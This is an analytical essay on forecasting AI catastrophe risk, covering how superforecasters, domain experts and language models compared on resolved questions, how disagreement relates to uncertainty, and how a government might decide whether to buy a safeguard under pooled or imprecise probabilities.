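Participants in the 2022 existential risk tournament answered both short-run and long-run questions. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress.

Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The questions were therefore enough to show that both groups forecast better than the public, but not which of the two was better.

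The groups did differ on AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
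| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

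Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Forecasters can do well on such questions by always expecting little to happen. That habit is sensible in most fields, but it would also produce an excellent record up to the year of a catastrophe.

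The scoring supports pooling. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, a gain several times the difference in accuracy between the groups.

### Accuracy and forecasts for 2100

The institute also divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared their forecasts of the risks by 2100. More accurate participants did not consistently give higher or lower forecasts. The institute describes the correlations between accuracy and these forecasts as "all close to zero", and none was statistically significant.

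With 169 participants, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −0.15 to 0.15, and it is wider if some people skipped questions. Even a correlation of 0.15 in either direction would mean that accuracy accounts for only about 2% of the variation in risk forecasts.

However, luck can hide a real relationship between skill and risk forecasts. If luck accounts for half of the variation in people's scores on 38 questions, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.14, which a study of this size could easily miss. The data therefore make a strong relationship unlikely but don't rule out a modest one in either direction.

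The result might also depend on which questions the analyst includes. On the four AI questions alone, the experts gave the actual outcomes probabilities 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, an analyst who treated each group as a single forecaster could multiply these ratios and favour the experts by about 65 to one. But all four outcomes reflect the same surprisingly fast progress in language models, so it is safer to count them as one piece of evidence and use the geometric mean, about 2.8.

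| How the analyst weights the groups | Experts' weight | Linear pool for extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 50% | 1.7% |
| By four AI results, as one piece of evidence | 74% | 2.3% |
| By four AI results, as independent evidence | 98% | 3.0% |

An analyst who scored all 38 questions would end up close to the first row. Someone using Cooke's weights would therefore have to decide whether hydrogen prices belong to the same field as AI catastrophe. They probably don't, but narrowing the field to AI leaves very few questions.

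Most of the tournament's short-run questions could not separate the participants most worried about AI from those least worried. A comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes the tournament's report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the two groups.

Karger and colleagues found that the participants most convinced of AI risk gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when they are in little danger of an embarrassing score. But someone who sincerely believes that AI will look fairly ordinary until it becomes very powerful would give the same pattern of answers, and 38 questions about the first three years can't show which explanation is right.

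Good forecasters outside the tournament do not all give low estimates. Another commenter on the same announcement pointed out that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the website Metaculus, which both did well in a separate forecasting competition, had higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but acknowledged that this was a tiny sample.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one.

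### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Newer forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer on AI and member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, compared forecasts from several groups, as well as his own, with 18 months of actual progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

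| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI completes three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024 | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054 | September 2026 |
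| Todd | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress | The largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI company leaders | Developments they expected within six months | Roughly six to 18 months |

The rows concern different questions, so the groups can't be ranked by the size of their errors. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and several of them depend on the same trend. His conclusion is still hard to dismiss, because nearly everyone erred in the same direction. The main exceptions were people whom critics had accused of exaggerating. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they raised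 the estimate to about 75% in July.

Todd attributes part of his error to reading benchmark scores on the wrong scale. Going from 2% to 4% doubles a score, so if the trend continues, the equivalent step from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. He was also unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one.

Some forecasts proved too low within weeks. In a late-2025 survey of the panel, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a hard coding test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the model had solved five of 15 problems, so one or two more or fewer would have changed the score considerably.

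Experts may learn from such surprises more quickly than superforecasters. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which AI experts and superforecasters predicted benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Both groups' forecasts were far too low at first. By the second year, the experts were better calibrated, while the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

Some forecasts of AI have been accurate or too high. The median forecast in Epoch AI's survey of volunteers was 40% for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same volunteers were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic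 indicators. Todd adds that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

Skill in geopolitical forecasting transferred only partly to AI. Superforecasters were as accurate as domain experts across the tournament's 38 questions, but less accurate about AI progress. This result doesn't establish whether they also underestimated the danger.

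### From faster progress to greater risk

An argument from a slow forecast of AI progress to a low forecast of AI risk needs four claims:

1. The forecaster expected AI's test scores to rise more slowly than they did.
2. AI will therefore gain dangerous abilities in the real world sooner than she expected.
3. Those abilities will make a catastrophe more likely, despite any safeguards.
4. Her forecast of the risk did not already allow for this.

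The evidence above supports the first claim for most forecasters but bears much less on the rest. AI systems have scored higher on tests than expected, without a matching surprise in output or employment, so test scores may be a poor guide to how quickly AI changes the world. But AI companies' revenue has also grown faster than superforecasters expected, which suggests that people find the systems useful.

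A 2025 study of biological risk comes closest to testing the whole argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

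Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. The experts had also estimated in advance how high the risk would be if this happened. An expert who gave both median answers should now put the risk at 1.5%, five times her original forecast.

But she might reasonably hesitate. When AI passes a test years earlier than expected, the test may have been easier, or less like real laboratory work, than people had assumed. Answering questions about failed experiments is not the same as helping an untrained person make a virus. When she gave her 1.5%, she assumed that the test was a good measure of danger, and the surprise gives her some reason to reconsider that assumption as well as the risk.

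Safeguards can also keep short-run accuracy from carrying over to long-run risk. The experts' median risk forecast was 1.25% in a scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Nearly all the added risk depended on whether these precautions were in place. A person could therefore be badly wrong about the speed of AI and still be right about the risk, if governments and companies reacted in time.

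The effect on forecasts of AI catastrophe depends on how much the forecaster thinks the speed of progress affects the risk. If we ignore intermediate speeds, her forecast is the average of her risk estimates for rapid and slow progress, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. The next table compares someone who holds the panel's median views on catastrophe by 2100 with an invented sceptic who thinks speed matters less. Both first give rapid progress a 20% chance, then raise it to 60%.

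| | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Forecast at first | Forecast after the surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's median expert | 10% | 2% | 3.6% | 6.8% |
| Invented sceptic | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.16% |

The two people make the same mistake about the speed of progress and correct it by the same amount, but the expert's forecast rises by 3.2 percentage points and the sceptic's by 0.04. Even if the sceptic became certain of rapid progress, her forecast would only reach 0.2%. It would rise further only if she changed her mind about what powerful AI would do, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about that.

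Some sceptics, including most of those in the adversarial collaboration, had already allowed for powerful AI this century. Learning that it will arrive in 2040 rather than 2070 would hardly change their view of whether it arrives by 2100, although it would leave more years before then in which something could go wrong.

But the speed of progress could matter more than this for the wider list of harms that those sceptics considered. They put the chance of such harms at 7.6% before 2100 and 12% in the following century. If faster progress brought everything they expected by 2200 forward to before 2100, their forecast for this century would rise to 19.6%, which is more than double their original forecast but still well below the concerned side's 35%.

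### Predicting other people's forecasts

The tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions, whose answers nobody can check for decades. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which organisers recruit people with good track records, split them into two separate teams, and pay each person more the closer her answer is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to research the question carefully and honestly, her best guess at that team's median is her own best estimate of the truth.

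Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers can fail if they expect the others to be lazy. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and all win a prize if their answers match. They could each answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Any of these answers wins if all three give it, so the prize alone doesn't favour the careful one. The problem disappears if everyone knows that at least one of the three will always do the work and they all believe that careful work leads to the same answer.

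The mathematics also shows when people should report what they really think. Leaving out the cost of effort, a forecaster who reports f has the penalty

a × (f − truth)² + b × (f − average of the other forecasts)²

Here a is how much she cares about the truth and b is the size of the financial incentive. She expects the smallest penalty if she reports

f = [a × her estimate of the truth + b × her guess at the others' average] ÷ (a + b)

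If she has no reason to think the others disagree with her, the two estimates are equal and she reports her honest view. But suppose she privately puts the risk from AI at 20% and expects the others to average 1%. If b is nine times a, her incentive is to report 2.9%, which hides most of her disagreement. The tournament avoided this by asking participants separately for their own forecasts and their predictions of other people's forecasts.

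Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could soon be checked. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 people to predict ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another, the reciprocal group, prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A third group had no incentive to be accurate. Median standardised error (lower is better) was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the group without an incentive. The first two did not differ significantly (p = 0.40). On a second measure, which used people's full ranges and not just their central estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03).

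The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to work about as hard as ordinary scoring does, but not that whoever best predicts the other forecasters is right about AI. Matching the superforecasters was a good strategy for oil prices because they were accurate, with a median error of −0.87. Nobody knows which panel, if any, is accurate about human extinction. If all the forecasters share a mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards them for it.

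Information that only one team has is also a problem. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. This reasoning works for a newspaper article in a foreign language, but less well for an argument about AI that the other team has heard and doesn't believe. Someone who finds the argument convincing still has to predict forecasts from people who don't.

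These limits matter because the tournament participants who best predicted other people's forecasts also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction, for every source of risk and not only AI. This pattern may be a sign of better judgment, but it could also arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do.

Suppose the true median forecast is 1%, and everyone's guess at that median falls halfway between it and their own forecast. Someone who puts the risk at 20% guesses 10.5%, which is 9.5 points too high, while someone who puts it at 0.1% guesses 0.55%, which is less than half a point too low. Both relied on their own views to the same degree, but the second looks far better informed about the group. If the median had been 20%, the first would have guessed it exactly and the second would have been wrong by about ten points.

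Karger and colleagues found that the people most convinced of AI risk overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts would be, which fits this explanation. People who gave high forecasts for AI also tended to give high forecasts for biological and nuclear risks, so the same people could have produced the pattern for every source. A government that used reciprocal scores as weights could give people extra influence simply because their views were close to the median.

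## Whether the spread measures how uncertain we should be

The spread of forecasts measures how far apart the forecasters are, not how unsure each of them is. Forecasts of AI catastrophe that run from 0% to 70% don't by themselves show that nobody knows the risk, and forecasts clustered around 10% wouldn't show that people had worked it out. Agreement within a group is a poor reason to trust the group, just as being close to the group median is a poor reason to trust a forecaster.

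### Uncertainty within and between experts

Suppose several experts forecast a quantity, such as the year in which AI systems will first run a large company. Expert i gives a distribution with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². If an analyst pools the distributions with equal weights, the mixture's mean, M, is the average of the experts' means. According to expert i, the expected squared distance between the true value and M is σᵢ² + (μᵢ − M)². Averaging this over the experts gives

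Variance of the mixture = average of σᵢ² + average of (μᵢ − M)²

The first term is the experts' own uncertainty and the second is their disagreement. The algebra is the same as in the diversity identity. Three invented panels of two experts show how the terms can trade off:

| Best estimates | Each expert's standard deviation | Variance within experts | Variance between experts | Standard deviation of the mixture |
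|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 and 2040 | 10 years | 100 | 0 | 10 years |
| 2034 and 2046 | 8 years | 64 | 36 | 10 years |
| 2032 and 2048 | 6 years | 36 | 64 | 10 years |

All three panels have the same pooled uncertainty, though someone who saw only the best estimates would think the first panel knew the answer and the third was guessing. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, disagreement made up about half of the variation, so the spread of best estimates alone would leave out the other half.

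For a yes-or-no event, let p be one forecaster's probability and P the average of all of them. The formula becomes

P(1 − P) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of the p's

| Forecasts of AI catastrophe | Average | Total variance | Share due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two forecasters who both say 10.06% | 10.06% | 0.090 | 0% |
| Two forecasters who say 20% and 0.12% | 10.06% | 0.090 | 11% |
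| 1,321 AI researchers in 2023 | 16.2% | 0.136 | 39% |
| 241 language models in 2026 | 10.2% | 0.092 | 2% |

The total depends only on the average. A government that adopts the linear pool's 10.06% is exactly as unsure whether the catastrophe will happen when the forecasters agree as when their odds differ by a factor of 208. (With the logarithmic pool, disagreement changes the pooled probability itself.)

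The spread does affect how far the pooled forecast could move. Evidence about which of the two disagreeing forecasters was right could move it from 10.06% to either 20% or 0.12%. If both had said 10.06%, the same evidence would not change it.

### What economists' forecasts show

Economics offers a good test of whether disagreement can serve as a measure of uncertainty, because respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters give both best estimates and probabilities for ranges of outcomes. Using an earlier form of the survey, Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros found in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (1987) that the spread of best estimates tended to be smaller than the uncertainty the forecasters stated, although the two rose and fell together to some extent.

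In *The Relationships among Expected Inflation, Disagreement, and Uncertainty* (2010), Robert Rich and Joseph Tracy found mixed support at best for using disagreement as a substitute for uncertainty. In a 2021 study of the European Central Bank's survey, they found that the link between the two was too weak to matter economically in both calm and volatile periods.

*Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (2010), by Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng, explains why the spread of forecasts can understate uncertainty. Part of each forecaster's error is her own, and part comes from shocks that nobody foresaw, such as a sudden rise in oil prices. The shared part moves everyone's error by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the spread. Total uncertainty is therefore disagreement plus the variance of future shocks. Disagreement is a reasonable guide to uncertainty over short horizons in a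 stable economy, when those shocks are small.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100 look far ahead at a subject that keeps changing. Even in economics, Reia and Fontanari found that the link between the spread of forecasts and their later error weakened as the horizon lengthened. On this evidence, the spread of AI forecasts is more likely to understate the uncertainty than to overstate it, though nobody has the data on spread and later error for AI risk needed to check this.

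### How many independent forecasters there are

Shared errors also limit how much a larger survey can help. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out the limit in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). Suppose that n forecasters' errors each have variance v, and that any two errors have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance

v × [1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n

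The average of m independent forecasters would have an error variance of v ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 forecasters | Worth of 1,321 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,321 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 93 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

At a correlation (r) of 0.3, the 1,321 researchers who answered the extinction question provide about as much information as 3.3 independent ones. Ten of them would provide as much as 2.7, so the other 1,311 add the equivalent of about 0.6 more. The total can't exceed 1 ÷ r, however many people respond.

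We can't tell from the answers to a single question how correlated the forecasters' errors are. The spread reflects only the unshared part of the errors, which has variance v(1 − r), where v is the variance of each forecaster's error and r is the correlation between errors. The researchers' answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If their errors were independent, their mean of 16.2% would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, each would have a standard deviation of 27.5 points, and the mean would typically be off by about 15. These figures are rough, since a probability can't fall below zero, but the same answers are compatible with either independent errors or a correlation of 0.3.

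We can estimate r only from questions that have resolved. The evidence so far suggests that r is well above zero for AI, because Todd found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public all underestimated recent progress. Errors about the speed of AI may not carry over to its danger, but people who rely on the same papers, news and trends could easily share both kinds of error.

### Whether outliers state wider ranges

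An expert whose estimate is far from those of equally informed colleagues has some reason to be less sure of it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025) tested whether experts behave this way. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part in its Delphi study of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms.

The experts estimated how AI at several levels of ability would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each stage and the damage. For each figure they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed one another's answers in a workshop led by superforecasters and estimated everything again.

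The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and her distance from the group varied among experts from 0.08 to 0.8, averaging 0.38. The expert at 0.8 was usually less sure when she was further from the others, while the one at 0.08 was almost as confident when she was alone in her view as when everyone agreed.

A low correlation can be reasonable, because an outlier who knows something the others don't should keep a narrow range. The researchers also acknowledge that the whole group might be far from the truth. A high correlation is ambiguous too, because hard questions can both scatter the best guesses and widen everyone's ranges without anyone reacting to the disagreement. Nine people's answers about one kind of attack can't establish how experts in general behave, but they do show that different people mean different things by the ranges they state.

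The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the assumed AI became more capable, but their disagreement about probabilities did not. The researchers suggest this may be because a probability can't exceed 1, while a quantity has no such limit. Some of the spread may have come from carelessness. One expert gave a figure for attackers using AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it, and another gave identical estimates for easy and hard benchmark tasks.

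The researchers then put the same questions to five simulated experts, each of them the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 given a different professional background. The simulated experts agreed more closely than the humans did. Their probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded in the risk model, and in some cases the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times as high. If the humans were closer to the truth, the simulated experts had agreed on a serious underestimate. The researchers suspect that the five personas may have been too similar to produce a real range of opinion.

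### Agreement among 241 language models

The closest agreement on existential risk itself has also come from language models. In November 2026, Kauk put the main extinction question from the 2023 survey, word for word, to 241 models from 33 developers, five times at each reasoning setting. The models' median answer was 10%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of the 23 points among the researchers surveyed.

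If the models' errors were independent, their mean of 10.2% would have a standard error of only 0.3 points. But if the errors had a correlation of 0.9, all 241 models together would be only as informative as about 1.1 independent forecasters, and the mean would typically be off by about 14 points. The spread would then be narrow because the errors were correlated.

Kauk has good reason to doubt that the models judged independently. In 18% of their explanations, they referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and more may have done so in reasoning he did not analyse. Their training data may have included the question and its published answers. The 2023 survey's medians were 5% for the general wording and 10% for the wording about losing control of AI, and 88% of the models' answers named loss of control as the most likely cause. A model could get about 10% from those figures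 without doing any reasoning of its own about AI. Developers may also have made the answers more similar by aligning their models in similar ways.

Copying doesn't explain everything, because the more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (units of text) to 13.2% at $16. Kauk considers whether capable models' estimates partly reflect information about their own abilities, but he can't tell from his data, and price is an imperfect measure of capability.

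The study also contains a clear case in which disagreement fell while uncertainty rose. The standard deviation between models' estimates was 5.5 points for those released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points for those released from then on. Each model also gave a 90% range for its estimate. The upper ends of these ranges were higher among newer models, while the lower ends didn't clearly change. The spread alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the models were becoming more certain.

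### A dashboard of AI forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses language models as forecasters. Every week, each model in a small group chooses its own web searches and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. Kauk's models, by contrast, had no web access.

The group is the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with at most one from each model family. At the launch in September 2026 they were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The Forecasting Research Institute takes the unweighted median of their forecasts. The table compares the first results, from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), with the answers that human experts on its panel gave to similar questions in May and June.

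| Death of at least 10% of the population | AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the other two forecasts must both lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models therefore roughly agreed, and Opus 5 was well below them. The median would have been the same if Opus 5 had said 0.01%. The institute also publishes the separate forecasts, which is useful because the headline median doesn't show the only large disagreement.

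Even the agreement of the other three is hard to interpret, because all four models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and search the same web, where they can find published forecasts of AI risk. If their errors had a correlation of 0.7, the four would provide about as much information as 1.3 independent forecasters.

The dashboard also shows how the models' risk estimates change if AI progress speeds up. Each model forecasts the highest score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then estimates the risk assuming faster progress than it forecast. When the models assumed a score at their own 75th percentile, their forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. These conditional forecasts are probably the least tested part of the exercise. Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional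 questions than on ordinary ones. The specialists he spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

### The dispute over AI forecasters' accuracy

The institute takes the models seriously mainly because of their record on ForecastBench, its test of how well AI systems predict real events. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A test of whether the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data gave no good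 reason to think their accuracy differed, though they didn't prove it was equal.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company, which sells superforecasters' work to clients, points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise often. The institute acknowledges that its statistical extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

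Professional forecasters and AI systems have also competed on the same Metaculus questions at the same time, so the comparison doesn't rely on an old human baseline. The professionals' large leads there, which Good Judgment cites, have nearly disappeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The latest gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

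Tests on live questions are also more convincing than backtests, in which researchers ask a model about events whose outcomes are already known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a forum post, warns that information about the outcome often leaks into such tests. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes good AI results in other recent tournaments as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, and he now thinks they are close.

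Good Judgment's other objection is that models can copy market forecasts. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the test can show a model the current market price. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. A forecaster who repeats the price can be as accurate as the market without adding anything to it. The company also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market trackers.

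Copying is a fair worry, but the benchmark doesn't show that superforecasters are clearly better than the market either. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, most of them AI systems. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they were given. None clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

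AI systems now forecast ordinary short-run questions about as well as the best people. But when they forecast catastrophe, they have no market price to follow, and the nearest equivalent is the published estimates of experts, who disagree. AI systems may also share human forecasters' blind spots about AI. Alexander notes that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI solved one within months.

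### Agreement needs explaining too

Analysts seldom ask why members of one group of forecasters agree about AI risk, though they often ask why forecasters disagree. Members may agree because they all examined good evidence and reached the right answer. They may also agree because they copied the same source, learned the same habits or joined the group already holding the same view, and then counting each forecast as independent evidence overstates how much evidence there is. For example, worry about AI is part of why people become AI safety researchers, and many superforecasters start from the same rule of thumb that the world usually changes slowly.

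An analyst could make this mistake by using a standard method for combining measurements, which weights each one by the inverse of its variance. If the analyst used the variance within each group, a language model's answer would get 25 times the weight of an AI researcher's, because the models' standard deviation is a fifth as large. The method is sound when measurements have independent errors, but here it would give the models' answers more weight because they resemble one another.

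Adding forecasters doesn't necessarily help, even when they disagree. On Metaculus, a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points behind the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. The larger team may have done worse because most of its members were less accurate, rather than because they shared errors. Researchers could test this by measuring how strongly the bots' errors were correlated on resolved questions. They could also use the result to estimate how many independent forecasters an AI panel is equivalent to.

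For existential risk, Kauk proposes withholding published risk estimates from a model's training data to see whether its answer changes, a test that doesn't have to wait for an outcome. If models trained this way still gave answers near 10%, copying would be a much weaker explanation for their agreement, although they could still share errors from the rest of their training data. If their answers scattered, the apparent consensus would have come largely from the surveys.

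## What each position tells a decision-maker to do

Suppose a government can buy a safeguard against AI catastrophe. Count everything the catastrophe would destroy as 100 units. The safeguard costs 0.5 units and removes a tenth of the risk. If the risk is p%, the government expects to lose p units without the safeguard, and 0.9p + 0.5 units with it, so

Net benefit of buying = 0.1p − 0.5

The purchase breaks even at a risk of 5%. Buying gains 1.5 units if the concerned forecaster's 20% is right and loses 0.488 units if the sceptic's 0.12% is right.

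### Buying on a single probability

A government that pools the forecasts, with or without weights, puts one number into the formula.

| How the government combines 20% and 0.12% | Risk | Net benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 10.1% | +0.51 | Buy |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 1.7% | −0.33 | Don't buy |
| Linear pool, 97% of the weight on the concerned forecaster | 19.4% | +1.44 | Buy |
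| Linear pool, 97% of the weight on the sceptic | 0.7% | −0.43 | Don't buy |

The two equally weighted pools lead to opposite decisions because the break-even risk lies between them. If the safeguard cost 0.1 units, it would break even at 1% and be worth buying under either pool. If it cost 1.5 units, the break-even risk would rise to 15%, and neither pool would justify buying it. A government should therefore work out its break-even risk before it tries to choose between the pools.

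In a linear pool, the decision changes when the concerned forecaster's weight w reaches about 25%, the solution to 20w + 0.12(1 − w) = 5. In a logarithmic pool, it changes when that weight reaches about 71%.

This makes weighting by track record less demanding than it seemed. The government only needs to know whether the concerned forecaster deserves more than a quarter of the total weight. Starting from equal weights, the sceptic's record would have to be better by a factor of about three to reverse the decision to buy, which is still not much evidence. If the two had also given 20% and 0.12% to each of six smaller, unrelated accidents, and none had happened, that would be enough.

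### Rules for a range

A government that treats the spread as deep uncertainty has only a range, from 0.12% to 20%, but expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, requires a single probability function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to the theory. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules that could replace it. Most of these rules start from the expected losses at the two ends of the range.

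| | Loss if the risk is 0.12% | Loss if the risk is 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 0.608 | 18.5 | 0.488 |
| Don't buy | 0.12 | 20 | 1.5 |

Regret is the difference between an option's loss and the loss from the best option at the same risk. Four rules give these results:

- **Plan for the worst case** (Γ-maximin). The worst expected loss is 18.5 units with the safeguard and 20 without it, so the government buys.
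- **Minimise the largest regret.** Buying could turn out to be a mistake worth 0.488 units and not buying a mistake worth 1.5, so the government buys.
- **Plan for the best case** (Γ-maximax). The best expected loss is 0.608 units with the safeguard and 0.12 without it, so the government doesn't buy.
- **Allow any option that is best under some probability in the range** (E-admissibility). Buying is best above 5% and not buying is best below it, so the government may do either.

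The rules differ more clearly in the most they would have a government pay for the same protection. A government that plans for the worst case would pay up to 2 units, and one that plans for the best case would pay up to 0.012. A government that minimises its largest regret would pay up to 1.006 units, the same as one that uses the equally weighted linear pool.

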